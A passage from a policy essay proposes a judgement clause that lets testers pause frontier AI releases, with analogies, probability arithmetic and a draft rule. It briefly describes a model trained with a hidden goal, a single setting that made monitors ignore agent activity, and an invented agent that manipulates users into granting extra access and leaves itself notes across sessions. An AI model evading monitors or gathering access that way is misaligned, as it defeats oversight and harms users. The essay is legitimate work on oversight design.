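Developers could plant faults in some models, ask testers to examine them alongside sound ones, and estimate how often the testers find real faults and how often they raise false alarms. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues did part of this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue a hidden goal, and three of four teams discovered it. But all the teams examined the same faulty model, so the exercise couldn't show how often they would have judged a sound model faulty. Testers will also look harder than usual if they know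 that somebody has planted a fault.

### How far the evidence applies to catastrophes

Most of these studies concern frequent decisions whose results appear within months or a few years. Nobody has a comparable record for AI catastrophes, which affects the case for both indicators and judgement.

The formulas in Grove's studies did well largely because their designers had fitted them to past cases with known outcomes. Nobody has fitted a capability threshold to a record of catastrophes. Experts choose the tests and the pass marks, so a threshold is more like an expert judgement that a company wrote down in advance than a fitted formula. Writing it down makes it harder to change under pressure, but doesn't make it as accurate as a well-tested formula. Grove's results are therefore weaker evidence against overriding an AI threshold than they first appear.

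Testers' judgement is not necessarily better than the indicators. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long disagreed about expert intuition, agreed in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that it is reliable only when the environment has regular patterns and people have had enough practice and feedback to learn them. Testers can get such practice at recognising deception or finding software flaws, but not at judging which flaws would lead to mass deaths. Their reports of specific things a model did should therefore count for more than their predictions of catastrophe.

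The hold rule also becomes harder to apply when the possible loss is enormous. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $200 billion, which is within the range OpenAI's framework covers, and a delay costs $100 million. A hold is worthwhile if the chance of a catastrophe is above 0.05%. If the chance before anyone objects is 0.001%, one objection of the kind described above raises it to 0.012%, which is too low to justify a hold. The same objection would raise a starting chance of 0.01% to 0.12%, which is high enough. The decision therefore depends on the starting chance, which a developer could not determine from any track record.

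This uncertainty matters less if there is a cheaper first step. If staff can investigate the objection for $10 million and would prevent the catastrophe if they found the fault, the required chance falls to one in 20,000, or 0.005%. One objection is then enough to justify investigating with either starting figure.

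## How a judgement clause for AI could be written

An investigation that takes little effort can be worthwhile even when nobody knows how likely a fault is, but someone must have the right to demand it. Intelligence agencies, bank regulators and hospitals have written rules about who can demand an investigation and what happens next. The table compares three of these rules with the nearest provisions at AI companies. OpenAI promised, after its failed GPT-4o update, to block launches over a model's behaviour, and Anthropic has stated that it is free to be more cautious than its policy requires.

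| | CRITIC message | Bank of England, risks not in VaR | Martha's Rule | OpenAI, blocking a launch | Anthropic, extra caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can invoke it | Any official in the US intelligence community | The bank or the Bank of England | Patients, families and staff | Unspecified | Unspecified |
| Evidence needed | A possible threat that leaders must know about at once | A material risk that the bank's model omits | A worry that the care team isn't acting on | Proxy measures or qualitative signals | Unspecified |
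| What must follow | The message goes to national leaders | The bank holds more capital | A different team reviews the patient | OpenAI blocks the launch | Nothing |
| Time limit | Original goal of ten minutes | A check at least every quarter | Rapid review | None | None |
| Direction allowed | Caution only | Caution only | Caution only | Caution only | Caution only |
| Written record | The message itself | The bank's calculation | NHS England publishes totals | None promised | None required |
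| Outside review | Readers outside the reporting office | Bank of England | Clinicians not responsible for the patient's continuing care | None promised | None required |
| Becomes an indicator later | Not required | Encouraged by the cost of extra capital | Partly, through a daily question to patients | Not required, though OpenAI promised a sycophancy test | Not required |

These provisions do not specify whom a worried employee at either company should tell or when to expect an answer. OpenAI also attached a drastic consequence to a vague standard of evidence, so a manager who wants to launch can always reply that the signals were not strong enough.

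### A right or a duty to object

Martha's Rule allows relatives to call for a review but doesn't require them to. CRITIC is closer to a duty, since officials who are unsure whether to send a message should send it. A duty could help testers who fear looking foolish, because they could say the rule required them to speak up. It could also produce warnings that nobody believes, as in the Soviet RYaN programme, where officers reported signs of an attack they did not expect.

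A company could instead give testers the right to object and require managers to answer. A duty to report makes more sense for events that need no interpretation, such as an agent reaching the internet when the test rules forbid it.

Testers also need this right well before a model is released. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version of a model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A clause that covered only releases would not have helped anyone who wanted to stop OpenAI's test on 27 June, so the judgement clause should also cover training and internal use.

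### One objector or several

Any one nurse can call an emergency team, but letting any one tester stop a release would stop many sound ones. Suppose that 2% of releases are faulty and that five testers examine every model independently. Each tester, like the one in the earlier example, objects to 60% of faulty releases and 5% of sound ones. How many faulty and sound releases the company pauses then depends heavily on how many objections it requires.

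| Objections needed | Faulty releases paused | Sound releases paused | Share of pauses with a real fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 5 | 99% | 23% | 8% |
| At least 2 of 5 | 91% | 2.3% | 45% |
| At least 3 of 5 | 68% | 0.1% | 92% |

Requiring two objections is a good compromise if a missed fault does much more harm than a delay. But the clause must set the size of the panel. With 50 such testers, at least two would object to 72% of sound releases, and managers would soon look for ways around the rule. Sometimes only one tester has the expertise to notice a problem, so a single objection should still lead to a review.

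A committee can decide how to respond to a tester's objection, but it shouldn't decide whether the objection counts. Otherwise the tester is like a nurse who has to persuade the patient's own doctor before calling for help. The committee should probably be small, because Edge and Liang found that countries were more likely to use capital buffers if their financial committees had fewer member agencies. One person can decide even faster, but at OpenAI and Anthropic the chief executive has a large part in the final decision and also answers for the cost of a delay.

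### A pause or only a review

If an objection leads only to a review, the company can launch the model before the review is finished. Pausing the launch by default prevents this, but objectors could then hold up a release indefinitely, which is the "filibuster" OpenAI wants to avoid. A time limit on the pause prevents that, but managers could then wait for the pause to end without investigating, which is a smaller problem. Managers should therefore have to publish an answer to the objection even if the pause has expired.

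The time limit should reflect how long an investigation takes. Staff may need several days to reproduce a strange behaviour and write a test for it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) asks outside reviewers to comment on a Risk Report within 30 days of receiving it. That is reasonable for a long document but too slow for a concern raised a week before a launch.

### Caution only, or relaxation too

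Indicators raise false alarms, so there is a case for letting people override them in both directions. A company may also avoid admitting that it has crossed a threshold that is too strict. GovAI reports that this was one of Anthropic's reasons for rewriting its policy in February 2026. Under the old rules, declaring that a model had reached a higher threshold could have led to very costly safeguards or a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare it.

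But a clause that permits relaxing the rules can easily become broader. GovAI traced one such "escape clause" through Anthropic's earlier policies. The first version applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second applied whenever another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. The study of sales forecasters gives another reason for caution, since their overrides would have improved accuracy much more if the companies had allowed only downward changes.

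A company can correct an overly strict threshold by amending its framework. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose amendments, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Amending the framework takes longer than overriding a threshold, which is an advantage when a release depends on the decision. A company could also promise that no amendment will apply to a model it has already tested.

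### Turning judgements into rules

The legal economist Louis Kaplow analysed the trade-off between rules and standards in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). Lawmakers who write a rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, decide its content in advance. If they write a standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, a court decides what it means after the driver has acted. A rule takes more work to write than a standard but less work to interpret each time, so rules suit situations that occur often, and standards suit rare or varied ones. A capability threshold with a fixed test is close to a rule, and a judgement clause is a standard.

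A rule is cheaper overall if

number of uses × (cost of each judgement − cost of applying the rule) > extra cost of writing the rule

Suppose staff need 1,000 hours to build a test for a danger and 20 hours to run it on each model, while judging the danger from scratch takes 100 hours per model. The test saves 80 hours each time, so by the 13th model it has saved more time than it took to build. A developer should therefore turn a concern into an indicator if it expects the concern to recur. For a severe danger, the test may be worth building much sooner, because the harm from one missed fault could far outweigh the staff's time.

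Kaplow was writing about courts, which usually apply a standard after the event and have no stake in the result. An AI company has to apply its judgement clause before a catastrophe, and it loses money if it decides against itself.

### The loophole objection

Given this conflict of interest, one can object that a developer that promises only to use its judgement has committed to nothing, because it can claim that any decision complied. Most published frameworks are already vague about important steps such as a pause, and often leave unclear who makes the final decision.

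A company might also use a judgement clause to excuse weak thresholds, by saying that its experts will catch whatever the tests miss. Anthropic's leaders used their judgement to hold back Mythos Preview, and three revisions later the company's policy still had no cyber threshold.

If the clause allows overrides only towards caution, nobody can use it to weaken the thresholds. But a developer could still leave cyberattacks out of its thresholds for years and rely on the clause each time a dangerous model appeared. To prevent that, the clause should require the developer to adopt an indicator after each concern it upholds, or explain publicly why it won't. Anthropic would have had to do one or the other after the Mythos decision.

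Published reasons also let outsiders compare decisions over time and notice, for example, that a company keeps using good user ratings to dismiss its testers' concerns. However, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) warn in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that courts or authorities may be able to demand documents such as incident reports once a company has shared them with evaluators. Staff who expect a lawyer to read their objections may write less candidly, so a company should publish its reasons without requiring testers to publish their original notes.

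GovAI accepts some flexibility for a different reason. It thought dropping the pause commitment made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, but on balance it preferred honesty about constraints to promises that companies would not keep. This is a good argument for modest promises, but it doesn't justify vague ones. A promise to answer every objection within three days is modest, and objectors can tell whether the company kept it.

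### Who could review these judgements

GovAI also complained in early 2026 that Anthropic would be "grading its own homework". Outsiders have gained more access since then. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a METR team. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto their reports.

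METR has been willing to disagree with Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic's management also doesn't fully control such reviews, because the company's policy lets the trust request one and requires the trust's approval of the reviewers.

However, METR can criticise a decision but cannot stop it, and Anthropic can require redactions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and say when they depended on redacted evidence, but readers cannot check much of the reasoning.

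The four assessors that OpenAI announced in November have narrower terms. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of alignment tests, in which Transluce's access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can take disputes to that committee.

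METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the fourth assessor, Goodfire, will work mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but points out that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

The limits on talking to staff matter most for a judgement clause, because a tester may mention a vague worry in conversation long before writing it down. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on a pre-approved list. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that the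 assessors can ask to speak to more employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

Apollo also can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, although Apollo can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Waiting is sensible for a security flaw, but it could delay news of a disputed release until after the launch.

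Even limited access can be useful. Charnock and colleagues report that in METR's first pilot at Anthropic, in March 2026, one evaluator spent three weeks attacking the company's monitoring of its AI agents. The evaluator found that changing a single setting could relabel an agent's activity so that the monitors ignored it. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators take serious unresolved concerns to the board and, if other mechanisms fail, to a government body. None of the arrangements at Anthropic or OpenAI gives the evaluators power to stop a release.

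Anthropic's staff can also report a suspected breach of the policy and choose who receives the report. The options include at least one executive who does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. The company also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly. If the policy included a duty to answer objections, staff could also report managers who ignored an objection, even if it concerned a danger the policy does not list.

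California's SB 53 bans retaliation against employees who report a "specific and substantial danger" to the authorities or to managers, but only if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents and the danger results from a catastrophic risk as the statute defines it. An engineer in another department, or a tester who felt that GPT-4o was slightly off, might have to rely on more general employment law. The closed list of catastrophic risks therefore limits who gets protection as well as what developers must assess.

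Illinois's new law, SB 315, will require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check that they comply with it. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, gives 2028 as the starting date. An auditor may be able to check whether a company followed a clause in its published framework, but a yearly audit would come too late to affect most launches.

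### A draft clause and an invented case

The following draft is only an illustration of these choices. No company has adopted it.

> Anyone who tests a model may object in writing to its training, use or release because of a possible severe harm, whether or not an indicator covers it. Reviewers outside the product team must answer within three working days. If two of the model's five assigned testers object independently, the company must pause the activity for ten working days. Only the board's safety committee may shorten or extend the pause. Within 30 days, the company must publish its decision and reasons, and either adopt a new indicator or explain why not. Nobody may use this clause to weaken a safeguard or excuse a crossed threshold.

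In this case, also invented, a developer plans to release an AI agent that handles people's email and bookings. On the Monday before launch, every test result is below its threshold. One tester has noticed that, in long conversations, the agent persuades some users to give it more access than their tasks need. Another has found that it leaves notes for itself in users' files and acts on them in later sessions. No indicator covers either behaviour. Together, the two could let the agent build up far more access than any user meant to give it.

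The testers file separate objections before discussing them. The launch was due the following Monday, so a pause of ten working days delays it by at least a week. If the panel is like the one in the earlier example, two objections from five testers mean an 18% chance of a serious fault, which is above the 10% that justified a delay there. With one objection, the chance would be 0.8%, and the clause would require a review but no pause.

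By Thursday, the reviewers have reproduced both habits and told the testers their concern is justified. Staff then build a test that combines the two habits. In nine of 200 simulated months of use, the agent ends up with access the user never meant to give. When engineers turn off the agent's ability to leave notes, the number falls to zero.

Zero in 200 is encouraging, but by a common rule of thumb the true rate could still be as high as 3 ÷ 200, or 1.5%. In a product with a million users, that would affect 15,000 people. The safety committee therefore extends the pause while engineers make the agent ask for confirmation before it accepts new access. The company later releases the agent, publishes its reasons and adds the combined test to its indicator set.

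If the reviewers had found nothing, the company could have launched a week late. Its managers might then have chosen more compliant testers for the next model, or quietly discouraged a second person from objecting. This would not appear in the published reasons, but an outside assessor who could speak freely to the testers might discover it.

### Where the analogies break down

In the invented case, the company still judges itself, whereas banks answer to a regulator with legal powers and Martha's Rule brings in a different clinical team. The board's safety committee is the nearest equivalent in the draft, but it belongs to the company that wants to release the model and depends on managers for much of its information. Charnock and colleagues compare embedded assessors with the resident inspectors at American banks, nuclear plants and meat processors. Those inspectors work for the government,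 while Anthropic and OpenAI invited their assessors and negotiated the terms.

Banks and hospitals also have many more past cases to learn from than AI developers do. NHS England counted more than 16,000 calls under Martha's Rule in less than two years. At the rates in the example, a rule requiring two objections from five testers would pause about 4% of releases. A company with 20 releases a year would average less than one pause a year and need over a decade to collect ten. Developers could learn faster by giving their records to an outside body to compare across companies. But most of those records would concern ordinary faults, so developers would learn little from them about how well testers recognise the early signs of a catastrophe.

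False alarms also have different consequences. An unnecessary call under Martha's Rule takes up some of a clinical team's time, but an AI company that pauses a launch for two weeks could lose customers or its lead over a competitor. Weak evidence that justifies a hospital review is therefore not always enough to justify a pause. The case for a pause is stronger when a company plans to publish a model's weights, because it can't recall them if the testers turn out to be right.
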